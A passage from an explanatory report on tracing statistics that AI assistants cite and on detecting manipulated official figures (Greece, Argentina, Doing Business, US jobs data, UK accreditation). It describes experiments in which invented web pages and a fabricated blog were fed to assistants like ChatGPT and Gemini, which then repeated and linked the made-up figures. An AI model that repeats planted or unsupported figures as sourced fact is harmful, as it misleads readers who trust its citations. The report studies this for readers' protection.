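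The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and between the two rounds Copilot's rate of serious sourcing problems in the BBC's own results fell from 27% to 10%. ChatGPT and Perplexity also improved, to between 10% and 15%, while Gemini stayed at about 47%. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, although Google and OpenAI had by then moved to newer models.

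*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six newer models and found little sign that those that link to sources more often are more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro gave a link least often, in 84.7% of answers, but ranked third for accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of answers but ranked fifth, at 85.0%. The rank correlation between linking and accuracy was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. With six models, only a very strong correlation would have reached significance, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate one.

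A citation can link to a real source that doesn't support the claim, so checking that the source exists is not enough. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked the references that three models gave in answers to open biomedical research questions. Among 4,649 references to real papers and trials, 37% supported the claim they accompanied, 47% supported it in part and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. A second model graded the same references and put the share of wrong papers at 11%.

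Much of the difference between other published rates arises because some studies count whole responses and others count single claims. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how pages get into AI answers, cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which only about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. If 11% of claims fail and an answer makes ten, about 69% of answers contain at least one failure, assuming that failures are independent. A response about the economy with ten figures is therefore quite likely to include one that its links do not support.

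### Official sites, aggregators and other sources

A link to the agency that produced a figure saves the reader most of the work of tracing it. No one seems to have published a count of how often assistants link to official sites when answering statistical questions, and the evidence from other subjects is mixed.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined 90 days of answers about commercial brands. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average, and 64% of its citations went to the brands' own websites. Gemini cited about ten pages per answer, and 83% of its citations went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit. If the same pattern held for statistics, a far larger share of ChatGPT's citations than Gemini's would lead to the producer of the figure. It may not hold, because companies work hard to make their sites visible to assistants and few statistical agencies have begun to.

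For contested political claims, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found Wikipedia among the most cited sources for most of the four assistants it tested, and Facebook in the top ten for most of them. In the EBU study, Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers, 58% of them from Wikipedia. Radio-Canada's parent company is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright, which may have pushed ChatGPT towards Wikipedia in these answers.

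The number of links also makes a figure hard to trace. *Sources of Truth* (2026) collected 1,140 answers to questions about mental health, and the median answer from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews had 10 to 12 citations. Few people will open them all. Perplexity gave no citations in only one of its 380 answers in that study, but in 96% of its answers in the study of brands. The difference probably reflects how each team accessed Perplexity.

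Some of the pages that assistants cite have no human author. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gathered 26,266 distinct pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. According to the survey of AI visibility research, the researchers could read 19,154 of them, and a detection program labelled about 16% of those as AI-generated. The figure is rough because detectors make mistakes in both directions. More than a quarter of the links led to pages that were inaccessible, removed or not text, which leaves a reader with no text to check.

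Businesses can also profit from being cited by assistants. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a network that publishes articles promoting its clients and found that assistants cited these articles, mostly through copies on portals and aggregators. In one round of testing, 41% of the citations from Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, were to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. A reader who found the same claim on three portals could mistake one paid article for three independent sources.

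### The stateglobe.com experiment

In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt tested what happens when the cited page is entirely invented. He works for Peec AI, a company whose customers want to appear in AI answers. He registered a new domain, stateglobe.com, and had a language model fill it with made-up statistics.

*I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes a site that covered 300 topics, such as how companies divide their budgets for search engine marketing, for each of 200 countries. For each combination, Yesilyurt used a script to prompt GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, for a page with five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. In the prompt, he requested projections for 2026 based on industry trends. The site looked like Statista, a commercial portal for statistics, and nobody checked any of the numbers.

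Yesilyurt's accounts differ on the scale. In the first, he reports making 60,000 pages in less than 30 minutes for under $10 in model fees. *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026), written seven months later, gives 50,000 statistics in a single day. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026), which summarises the detailed post on Peec AI's blog, gives about 50,000 pages at a cost of about $50, and mentions 15,000 list articles that Yesilyurt added later. By either cost figure, a page of statistics cost about a tenth of a cent or less.

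OpenAI's crawler GPTBot, a program that collects web pages, found the site within minutes and made more than 29,000 requests in 12 hours. Over one three-hour period it made more than 5,200 requests, while Google's crawler made 11. Google nonetheless indexed almost the whole site within a week. Two updates to Google's search then sharply cut the site's visibility, and Cornelißen reports that pages now mostly appear in search results only 5 to 20 times.

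ChatGPT kept using stateglobe. ChatGPT-User, a separate OpenAI program that opens pages while ChatGPT is preparing an answer, fetched the site's pages about 72,000 times in 30 days. Google Analytics, which measures visits, attributed more than 10,000 visits since March to people arriving from ChatGPT. Over 330 other domains linked to the site, including those of Shopify, DHL and Bluehost.

The numbers also spread to documents written by people. Yesilyurt found them in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a report from a Canadian community of influencers.

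Yesilyurt calls the process citation laundering. A model generates an unfounded figure, and a web page presents it with a year and a country attached. An assistant repeats it with a link, and an analyst copies it from the answer into a report. The next reader finds it in a bank's research note and has no reason to suspect that it was machine-generated. The figure is still unfounded, but, in Yesilyurt's words, "every citation made it look more trustworthy".

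Readers should treat the results with some care. Peec AI benefits when companies worry about what assistants cite, and its blog post ends with advice on preparing statistics pages for language models. The measurements come from Yesilyurt's own accounts, and outsiders cannot check them. In March he did compare the IP addresses of supposed OpenAI visitors with the ranges OpenAI publishes, to keep impostors from inflating the count. As Cornelißen points out, Yesilyurt examined only ChatGPT, and he does not identify the study or the financial group precisely enough for others to look them up. Without the documents, readers cannot confirm that the writers found the figures through ChatGPT rather than an ordinary search.

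ChatGPT may also have fetched pages without using them, so 72,000 fetches could mean far fewer answers with false numbers. The site covered marketing and web technology, on which statistical agencies publish little. The experiment shows ChatGPT using invented figures on topics with few sound ones, but it does not test whether ChatGPT would choose a page of invented figures over BEA's page on economic growth.

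Yesilyurt made the deception hard for software to detect. The homepage had a notice saying that AI had generated the site, but he encoded it so that browsers displayed it and crawlers received only an empty space. A person who followed a link and then looked at the homepage could have learned this in seconds. Even without the notice, they could not have traced the figures beyond the site, because the pages had no survey, sample or collecting organisation behind them.

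A second test suggests that the weakness goes beyond ChatGPT. In February 2026 a BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, published a blog post of invented facts about eating hot dogs. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated them, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that Claude was not fooled, and that the assistants occasionally noted that the claims might be a joke until Germain wrote on the page that it was not satire. The test used only one post on a trivial subject, with little else online to contradict it.

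### Invented references under a trusted name

Stateglobe had no reputation, but its figures gained credibility as others cited them. A large consultancy's reputation can make unfounded claims credible from the start. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents (Öz, 2026, *AI Faydalarına Dair Makalenin Yanılgıyla Dolu Olduğu Ortaya Çıktı*). KPMG withdrew it after GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, checked its references.

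InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) reports that five of the 45 references pointed to real sources. Another 28 used the names of real organisations or articles but had altered titles and invented publication details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero judged about half of the report's claims to be invented or wrongly attributed.

GPTZero profits from such discoveries, but the companies named in KPMG's report backed up part of GPTZero's findings. KPMG had written that the airline Emirates ran an AI chatbot called Sara that could change bookings by itself, but Sara was a mobile assistant from 2023 that could not make bookings. The Swiss bank UBS called KPMG's account of its AI agents factually incorrect, and the Swiss railway SBB denied that its passengers planned journeys with AI tools that minimise carbon emissions.

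Anyone who tried to open the references could have found most of these errors before publication. They took about eight months to come to light, and by then some of the false claims had reached ChatGPT and Gemini. An assistant that repeats one of these claims can now link to an article that quotes KPMG, and a reader who checks only that article will find the claim attributed to a respected firm.

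## Judging whether an official figure has been manipulated

A number traced back to the agency that published it may still be false. Between 2007 and 2013, Argentina's statistical agency reported annual inflation of roughly 7% to 11% while prices rose about twice as fast. An AI assistant that repeats one of those rates today, with a link to the agency's table, quotes its source correctly but misinforms the user.

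A figure is manipulated when someone alters its data, method or release to get a result they want. Revisions and honest errors lack that motive. A published table rarely shows which of these happened, so an outsider needs evidence about who changed what and why, or an independent measurement of the same thing.

### Greece's deficit

EU governments must avoid excessive deficits, so they report their deficit and debt to Eurostat twice a year. Eurostat checks the figures but does not compile them. In April 2009 it validated a Greek deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008. Greece held an election that October, and in the same month its authorities sent Eurostat two different sets of tables, according to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010). The later set raised the 2008 deficit to 7.7% and the planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%.

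Only the change to Greece's 2008 deficit revised a statistic. The 2009 figures were forecasts for a year that had not ended, and the Commission attributed the increase in the forecast to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. Revisions to past deficits as large as the 2008 one were extremely rare in other member states, but Greece had made them several times.

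Part of the cause was bad bookkeeping. Officials passed on some figures by telephone, without written records, and it was often unclear who was responsible for them. But the Commission also found that the statistical office was not independent of the finance ministry, which exposed the deficit figures to political pressure and the electoral cycle. The Commission's report used the phrase "deliberate misreporting", as EUobserver noted. Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper, listed the categories involved, each worth hundreds of millions of euros. They included EU grants, hospital liabilities and write-offs on swaps (contracts in which two parties exchange future payments). Leaving out unpaid hospital bills, for example, makes the reported deficit smaller, because EU accounting rules count spending when the government receives the goods, whether or not it has paid.

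Eurostat had suspected the Greek figures for years. It found misreporting on 11 issues in 2004, and by 2009 it had made ten inspection visits and published Greek data with a formal reservation five times. But it had no power to audit the underlying accounts. The system relied on governments to cooperate in good faith, and the Commission admitted in its report that "deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation". In February 2010 the Commission opened legal proceedings over Greece's duty to report reliable budget statistics, according to European Sources Online. EUobserver reported that the Commission would also seek audit powers for Eurostat, which EU governments granted that summer.

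The estimate of Greece's 2009 deficit kept rising after the year had ended. ForexLive (2010) reported a deficit of 13.6% of GDP in April 2010, and *The Greek data crises* dates the last increase to November, when the debt figure also reached 126% of GDP, up from 100%.

| Date | Deficit for 2009, share of GDP | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7% | Government plan |
| October 2009 | 12.5% | New forecast after the election |
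| April 2010 | 13.6% | Estimate for the completed year |
| November 2010 | 15.4% | Corrected estimate |

Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent two decades at the IMF, became head of ELSTAT, Greece's new statistical authority, in August 2010. He produced the November estimate and sent it to Eurostat without a vote by ELSTAT's board. Prosecutors opened an investigation in September 2011 and later charged him with inflating the deficit.

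Greece asked for its first international bailout in April 2010, more than three months before Georgiou took office, so the dates do not support the claim that his corrected figures caused the crisis. Many Greeks still blamed the figures, and even bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026), an article sympathetic to Georgiou, calls his disclosure the spark that lit the crisis.

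In February 2019, Greek judges cleared Georgiou for the third time of inflating the deficit. He was convicted of a lesser charge, violation of duty, for not putting the deficit figure to a board vote. A panel of three judges unanimously acquitted him of that charge in December 2016, but a second trial in 2017 convicted him, and the supreme court upheld the conviction in June 2018, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021). He received a two-year suspended sentence. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) points out that he had followed the principle of professional independence in the European Statistics Code of Practice. A vote would have allowed the board to choose a lower figure.

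The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Georgiou's trial had been unfair, as Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case* explains, and in 2025 Greece's supreme court agreed to reopen the case. The Greek court annulled his conviction in 2026, fifteen years after the investigation began, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). The best evidence that Georgiou's numbers were sound is that Eurostat has validated Greek fiscal data without reservation since November 2010, as Euro2day's *Eurostat* reports.

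### Argentina's consumer price index

Greek officials mostly misreported what the state had spent, while Argentina's government interfered with the measurement of prices. In early 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, the mathematician in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistical office. She had resisted pressure from Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, to reveal which shops her staff visited. Statistical offices keep such lists secret because a government that knows the shops can press them to hold down the prices used in the index.

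Official inflation fell soon afterwards and stayed near 10% a year. The low rate saved the government money because interest on many of its bonds was tied to the index. It also made official poverty look lower, because the poverty line rises with prices.

Several provinces still collected their own prices, and the figures from San Luis in particular were far above INDEC's. Private economists also published estimates that put inflation at 20% or more. In 2011 the government fined consultancies that did so, and opposition members of Congress, whom it could not fine, began publishing an average of the private estimates each month. *The Economist* dropped INDEC's inflation rate from its tables in 2012.

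The IMF requires members to supply accurate data, and on 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP figures, the first time it had censured a country for this. The censure was a formal declaration that could have led to further sanctions if nothing changed, but the fund did not impose any. Argentina introduced a new price index in 2014. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the price statistics, rebuilt the agency and published another index in June 2016. The IMF lifted the censure that November. In 2024 a federal court convicted Moreno for his part in the manipulation.

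Since 2016, Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, has attached a warning to the statistics it published between January 2007 and December 2015, telling readers to treat them with reservations unless it has since revised them. It has not replaced the old numbers with correct ones, because nobody can go back and collect the missing prices. The warning is metadata, so a program that copies only the table will lose it.

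The index was disputed again in February 2026, when INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned days before the agency was due to introduce updated spending weights. The government postponed the change. The weights in use came from a household survey of 2004 and 2005 and gave less importance than the new ones to services, whose prices had risen quickly. This dispute was over method and timing. It differed from the events of 2007 because the old weights were public and anyone could estimate how the new ones would have changed the rate. Still, it is a warning sign when a minister has a say over when a new method starts.

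### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

International bodies can manipulate figures too. From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report that scored countries on measures such as the time it takes to register a company. Governments had a motive to complain about their ranks, because they advertised them to investors and reformed laws to improve them.

Bank staff reported the irregularities in June 2020. The bank suspended the report in August and reviewed the data. It found improper changes affecting China in the 2018 edition, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The 2018 edition ranked China 78th, but its data supported 85th.

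WilmerHale, the law firm the bank hired to investigate, described in September 2021 how this had happened. A draft showed China falling seven places. Chinese officials had complained about their rank, and the bank's leaders were then seeking member countries' support for a capital increase. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to find a way to raise China's score. Staff then revisited the answers behind three indicators: starting a business, access to credit and paying taxes. Their edits raised China's overall score by less than one point out of 100, which restored its old rank because many countries had similar scores.

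Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, rejected the findings. The IMF's board reviewed them in October 2021, said they did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in post. The bank had already ended the series. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies, and the second edition covered about 100. The bank publishes the underlying data so that others can recalculate the scores, and it gives no overall ranking.

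The change to China's score came to light because a record showed who had asked for which change and employees were willing to report it. Recalculating the score would not have exposed it, because the arithmetic was right and staff had altered the inputs. An outsider would also have struggled to catch it by measuring the same things again, since many inputs were judgements about how to read a law.

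### The US jobs figures of 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its estimate for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Within hours President Donald Trump ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", but gave no evidence beyond the size and timing of the revisions.

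The revisions came from BLS's regular monthly process. BLS surveys about 121,000 businesses and public bodies and publishes a first estimate when roughly two thirds of the replies have arrived. A second estimate follows a month later and a third a month after that, when BLS has more than nine in ten replies. Each time, it also recalculates the adjustment for seasonal patterns such as school holidays. Once a year it compares the survey with a nearly complete count from employers' unemployment insurance records. The downward revisions for May and June were unusually large, but even the final estimate of a monthly change has a margin of error of well over 100,000 jobs.

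Statisticians from both parties rejected the accusation. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to run the bureau in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He and other former officials explained that the commissioner does not compile the estimate and sees it only a couple of days before release, after staff have finished it. To rig it, a commissioner would need many career employees to cooperate and keep quiet, and the altered totals would later have to match insurance records.

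Trump also wrongly accused BLS of inflating job growth before the 2024 election to help his opponent. In August 2024, eleven weeks before the vote, the bureau announced that its annual check would probably remove 818,000 jobs from its estimates, which hurt the Biden administration.

The most telling evidence is that BLS kept revising the numbers down after McEntarfer left. In September 2025, under an acting commissioner, it lowered its June figure again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs. Its annual check, published in February 2026, lowered the March 2025 job count by a further 898,000 and cut the gain for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If she had invented the weakness to embarrass the president, her successors would have had reason to revise the numbers up.

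The early estimates do have flaws. Fewer employers answer the survey than a decade ago, and the annual check lowered the totals for several years in a row, which suggests a fault in how the bureau estimates jobs at newly opened firms. These are quality problems that the bureau itself documents. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, to lead it, then withdrew the nomination in September 2025. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau. The dismissal of the previous commissioner harms whoever holds the post, because readers now have a reason to wonder whether a strong jobs report reflects the economy or a commissioner's fear of being fired. Laws that protect chief statisticians from dismissal exist partly to prevent that doubt.

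### Collecting prices independently

Outsiders depend less on an agency's honesty when they can measure the same thing themselves. Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist, wrote software that recorded the prices on supermarket websites every day. His 2013 paper *Online and Official Price Indexes* covers the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries from October 2007 to March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his index followed official inflation closely. In Argentina, it rose by about 20% a year, while the official rate was about 8%.

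The comparison with four other countries makes the result persuasive. A supermarket index leaves out rent, transport and most services, and its weights are rough, so these flaws alone could explain a gap in one country. But the same method matched the official figures in Brazil and Chile. Something specific to Argentina must explain the gap there, and the dismissals at INDEC are an obvious candidate.

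A difference of twelve percentage points a year understates what happened to the price level, because inflation compounds. If prices really rise at rate r and the agency reports rate s, then after t years the true price level exceeds the official one by a factor of

((1 + r) / (1 + s))^t

Over the 41 months of Cavallo's data, prices would rise by 86% at 20% a year and by 30% at the official rate of 8%. Goods therefore cost 43% more than the official index implied (1.86 / 1.30 = 1.43). A pension that rose in line with the official index would have lost about 30% of its buying power. After eight years at the same two rates, the true price level would be 2.3 times the official one.

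Online price collection works best for goods that shops sell at posted prices, and it would do little to expose a false unemployment rate or deficit. A government can also press a few large supermarkets to hold down the prices on their websites, which would make the independent index too low as well. A small gap between the official and independent figures is not evidence of manipulation by itself. If an online index showed 3.4% inflation for a country whose agency reported 3.0%, the difference in coverage would be enough to explain the gap. The comparison exposed Argentina's false inflation figures because the gap was huge and lasted for years.

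### Comparing growth with night lights

Reported GDP growth can be checked against satellite records of the Earth's brightness at night, which go back to the 1990s, because places that grow richer tend to grow brighter. Luis Martínez used this relationship in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a 2022 paper covering 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He reasoned that a government can inflate its GDP figures but has little reason or ability to falsify what a foreign satellite records.

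In simplified form, he estimated the equation

ln(GDP) = a + b · ln(lights) + c · A · ln(lights)

where A is a score that rises as a country becomes less free, on the ratings of the American organisation Freedom House. He also allowed for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in a given year, such as a new satellite. The number b is the percentage rise in GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light in the freest countries. If governments everywhere reported honestly, and light tracked growth equally well everywhere, c would be zero. Martínez found that it was positive. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and he estimated that they overstate annual growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy really grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

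Autocracies may also have more oil or heavy industry than democracies, which could change how much light a unit of GDP produces. Martínez tested many such characteristics, and the gap remained. It appeared in the parts of GDP that rest on governments' own information but not in those that outsiders can verify more easily. It was also absent while countries were poor enough to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans, when reporting a higher income could lose them aid. Both patterns are consistent with governments exaggerating when they have a motive to, and would be hard to explain by differences in oil or industry.

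The 35% is an average across a group, so it cannot be subtracted from one country's growth rate. Light is a noisy measure for a single country in a single year. A city that changes its street lamps may look dimmer from orbit, and older sensors could not register further brightening in the centres of large cities. A software company also adds a lot to GDP but hardly any light. Finding out whether one government lied about one year requires evidence closer to the source. The result is more useful as a reason to look harder at growth figures from countries where nobody is free to contradict the official numbers.

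### Testing the digits

Light and prices require data from outside the agency. Digit tests need only the suspect figures. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is far more often 1 than 9. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

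Growth explains why low first digits are more common than high ones, the pattern described by Benford's law. A budget of €1 million has to double before its first digit becomes 2, while a budget of €9 million needs to grow by only 11% before its first digit becomes 1. A number that grows by a steady percentage therefore has a low first digit most of the time. The law holds well for data that range over several powers of ten, such as the items in a national budget. It does not hold for unemployment rates, most of which lie between 3% and 10%, or for adults' heights in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1.

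People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly, and auditors use the law to choose which accounts to examine. Bernhard Rauch and three colleagues applied it to governments in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011). They took the figures behind the deficit and debt reports that EU countries had sent to Eurostat for 1999 to 2009, counted the first digits and measured how far the counts departed from the law, using the chi-squared statistic:

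χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The sum runs over the nine digits. If the data follow the law, χ² will exceed 15.5 only about 5% of the time. Among the euro countries, Greece's data departed furthest from the law on average, and the researchers suggested that Eurostat could use the test to decide where to look.

The finding about Greece is weaker because the paper appeared after the country's misreporting was widely known. Belgium's figures also departed strongly from Benford's law, and no comparable scandal followed there. Even if all 297 sets of figures (27 countries over 11 years) were honest and followed the law, about 15 would be expected to exceed the 5% threshold by chance. A real departure can also have an innocent cause, such as a rule that requires reporting only above a certain amount, or a large programme whose payments are all of similar size.

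Passing a Benford's law test doesn't prove that figures are genuine, just as failing one doesn't prove that they were manipulated. If someone multiplies every item in a budget by 0.8, the new figures will follow the law about as well as the old ones did. Leaving out hospitals' unpaid bills barely changes the distribution of first digits among the remaining items. Anyone who knows the formula can also write a short program that invents figures to fit the law.

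### Telling manipulation from revision and error

The size of a revision is a poor guide to whether a figure has been manipulated. When an agency sharply revises a past figure, the older number is often the false one, as with Greece's 2008 deficit. Prosecutors in Athens treated that correction as the offence, and Trump similarly took revisions to the US jobs figures as evidence of manipulation. A manipulated series may have very small revisions, because whoever controls it does not want to reopen it. The manipulated inflation rate published by INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, looked remarkably steady.

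It is better to check whether the change followed a procedure that the agency had set before it knew the result. The European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010), the annex to its report, compares Greek budget data with those of other member states. In most member states, the figures for the previous year are fairly stable between April and October, with some changes as the final accounts come in, and one would expect the same of Greece. But in the Greek tables the content of individual items changed as well. Late data can explain a change in an amount, but a change in what an item contains needs a separate explanation, preferably in writing.

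Outsiders can also test whether an agency's revisions lean in one direction over time. If its first estimates are honest and unbiased, later revisions should go up about as often as down. The test divides the average revision over n months by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the revisions. A result beyond about 2 in either direction is hard to attribute to chance. For example, if revisions average −20,000 jobs with a standard deviation of 60,000, the result is an unremarkable −1.2 over 12 months but −2.3 over 48 months. A persistent bias can come from a flawed model as easily as from a dishonest official. It is more reasonable to suspect manipulation if the bias also follows somebody's interests, for example by disappearing after elections or changing sign with the government.

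Honest errors usually look different from manipulation, because the agency reports them itself and they often hurt the government. In June 2025 Britain's ONS announced that its April inflation figure of 3.5% should have been 3.4%, and explained that a government department had supplied wrong data on vehicle tax. It left 3.5% in the published series because its policy is not to revise the index. An AI assistant that gives that figure without the ONS's note will therefore match the official table but repeat a known error.

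How a government treats critics of its figures is one of the few signs of manipulation that a reader with no statistical training can use. Argentina fined economists for publishing competing figures, whereas the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its own revision history and detailed methods. An agency that lets outsiders repeat its calculations gives them a chance to catch manipulation. Independent regulators who accredit statistics check for many of the same things in advance. A digital signature on the file would not reveal manipulation, because it can prove only that INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, issued the number.

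A reader who has a figure from an assistant and no time to run tests can check it most quickly by searching for the agency's name and the reference period together with words such as "reservation", "censure" or "irregularities". Eurostat's reservations about Greece, the IMF's censure of Argentina and the World Bank's review were all public, and each named the country and the years concerned. But the censure of Argentina came six years after the interference, and until then anyone who searched had to rely on figures from the provinces and private economists.

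## Certifying that a statistic meets professional standards

Most readers cannot repeat an agency's survey or inspect its records, so they depend on someone else to check its work. In Britain, a regulator examines individual statistics and lets those that pass carry a label. In the EU, experts review each country's statistical office as a whole, and the IMF monitors whether governments publish key figures on time.

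### The British code

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 requires the UK Statistics Authority to maintain a code of practice. The Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), judges statistics against that code. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) is also part of the Authority, so one board oversees both the regulator and the largest producer it regulates.

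The third edition of the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), which OSR released in October 2025, has ten standards under the headings of trustworthiness, quality and value. The trustworthiness standards are mostly about conduct. For example, a department's chief statistician decides the methods and timing of a release, which must not include ministers' statements. The quality standards require producers to watch for bias in their sources, estimate the error where they can and explain limitations prominently. The value standards concern whether people can find, understand and use the figures.

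All official statistics fall under the code, but only some carry OSR's confirmation that they meet it.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Official statistics | The producer must follow the code, but OSR may never have checked |
| Accredited official statistics | OSR has assessed the statistics and confirmed that they meet the standards |
| Official statistics in development | The producer is still developing and testing the statistics with users |

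### How a statistic gains and loses accreditation

A producer first writes to OSR to request an assessment, and OSR publishes the letter. OSR's *The compliance review process* describes what follows. Staff study the published releases and internal documents on quality, then question the producer, its data suppliers and people who use the figures. Their draft report lists requirements, which are changes the producer must make to gain or keep accreditation. The deadline can be three months for small changes and a year or more for large ones. A committee of the Authority's non-executive directors makes the final decision. If it approves, OSR publishes a letter summarising the evidence, and the producer must display a badge with the statistics.

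An assessment therefore tests how a producer works. It does not normally include recalculating the figures from the raw data.

OSR can withdraw accreditation when a statistic falls well short of the code. Its main concern is that the accreditation badge could lead people to trust a misleading figure. According to its *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation*, OSR suspends accreditation if the producer can fix the problem within 12 months and cancels it otherwise. A producer that wants to give up the badge needs OSR's approval.

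OSR's *State of the UK Statistical System 2026* (2026) reports that withdrawals rose from 4 in the year to March 2024 to 16 the next year and 23 the year after. OSR sees the increase as partly a healthy sign that producers and the regulator take the code seriously. That is plausible, since producers requested some of the withdrawals themselves, but it does not explain why there was more to withdraw. Problems with a single source led to 14 of the 16 withdrawals. The next year, 13 of the 23 came from other quality or method problems, so the problems had spread beyond that source.

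### The Labour Force Survey

The single source was the Labour Force Survey, in which the ONS interviews households to estimate employment and unemployment. The share of approached households that took part fell from 36.2% in early 2020 to 12.7% in the third quarter of 2023. In October 2023, an ONS deputy director warned colleagues that the sample for one industry had "collapsed to only five individuals", according to emails reported in Uhlig's *Labour force survey 'collapsed to only five individuals' ONS internal emails reveal*.

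The ONS withheld the estimates due that month. In November Ed Humpherson, the head of OSR, told the ONS in *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* not to publish any new estimates as accredited until OSR had reviewed them. The estimates had kept their accreditation as response to the survey fell, and the label changed only after the ONS had stopped publishing them.

Estimates returned in February 2024 without the badge. Other statistics that relied on the survey also lost the badge, including figures on smoking, trade union membership and healthy life expectancy. The ONS went back to interviewing people at home, paid respondents more and hired interviewers, and the response rate recovered to 33.4% in early 2026. That May and June, the survey lost about 1,200 interviews because an operational error left it with too few telephone interviewers.

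In August 2026, McKeown and Woolford told OSR in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* that the ONS would not seek to regain accreditation and would instead put forward the Transformed Labour Force Survey, an online-first replacement. OSR then cancelled the suspended accreditations, and *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford* listed 20 affected outputs from eight producers. By then some of the suspensions had lasted well over two years, although OSR's guidance allows 12 months with a short extension.

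Humpherson wrote that the cancellation did not reflect concerns about the quality of the statistics. The figures' formal status declined even though the survey behind them improved that year. The ONS has postponed moving its headline figures to the new survey from November 2026 to 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers. Britain's main unemployment rate is therefore unlikely to carry the badge before then.

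Economists' opinions broadly match the labels. *The Usefulness of ONS Statistics*, a September 2026 CfM-NIESR survey, asked 18 economists how much confidence they had in ONS figures. About three-fifths had high confidence in consumer prices, while half had low or very low confidence in labour market statistics.

### Peer review in the European Union

The European Statistics Code of Practice dates from 2005 and covers many of the same subjects as the British code. Its 16 principles concern the independence and resources of statistical offices, their methods and the quality of what they publish. It applies to Eurostat, the national statistical offices and other national bodies that produce European statistics.

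In the EU, a small team of outside experts reviews each national statistical office, but member countries have no common badge for individual statistics. The office fills in a questionnaire about its practices, and the team visits to interview its managers, government departments and users. The team publishes a report with recommendations, the office replies with a plan, and Eurostat tracks progress on the plan. The third round of reviews ran from 2021 to 2023.

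A review of a whole office covers matters that an assessment of one statistic could miss, such as who can dismiss the chief statistician. But these reviews have been years apart, and a survey can deteriorate a long way in between. Many reviewers are current or former statisticians from other offices, so they know what to look for but are judging colleagues.

### The IMF's data standards

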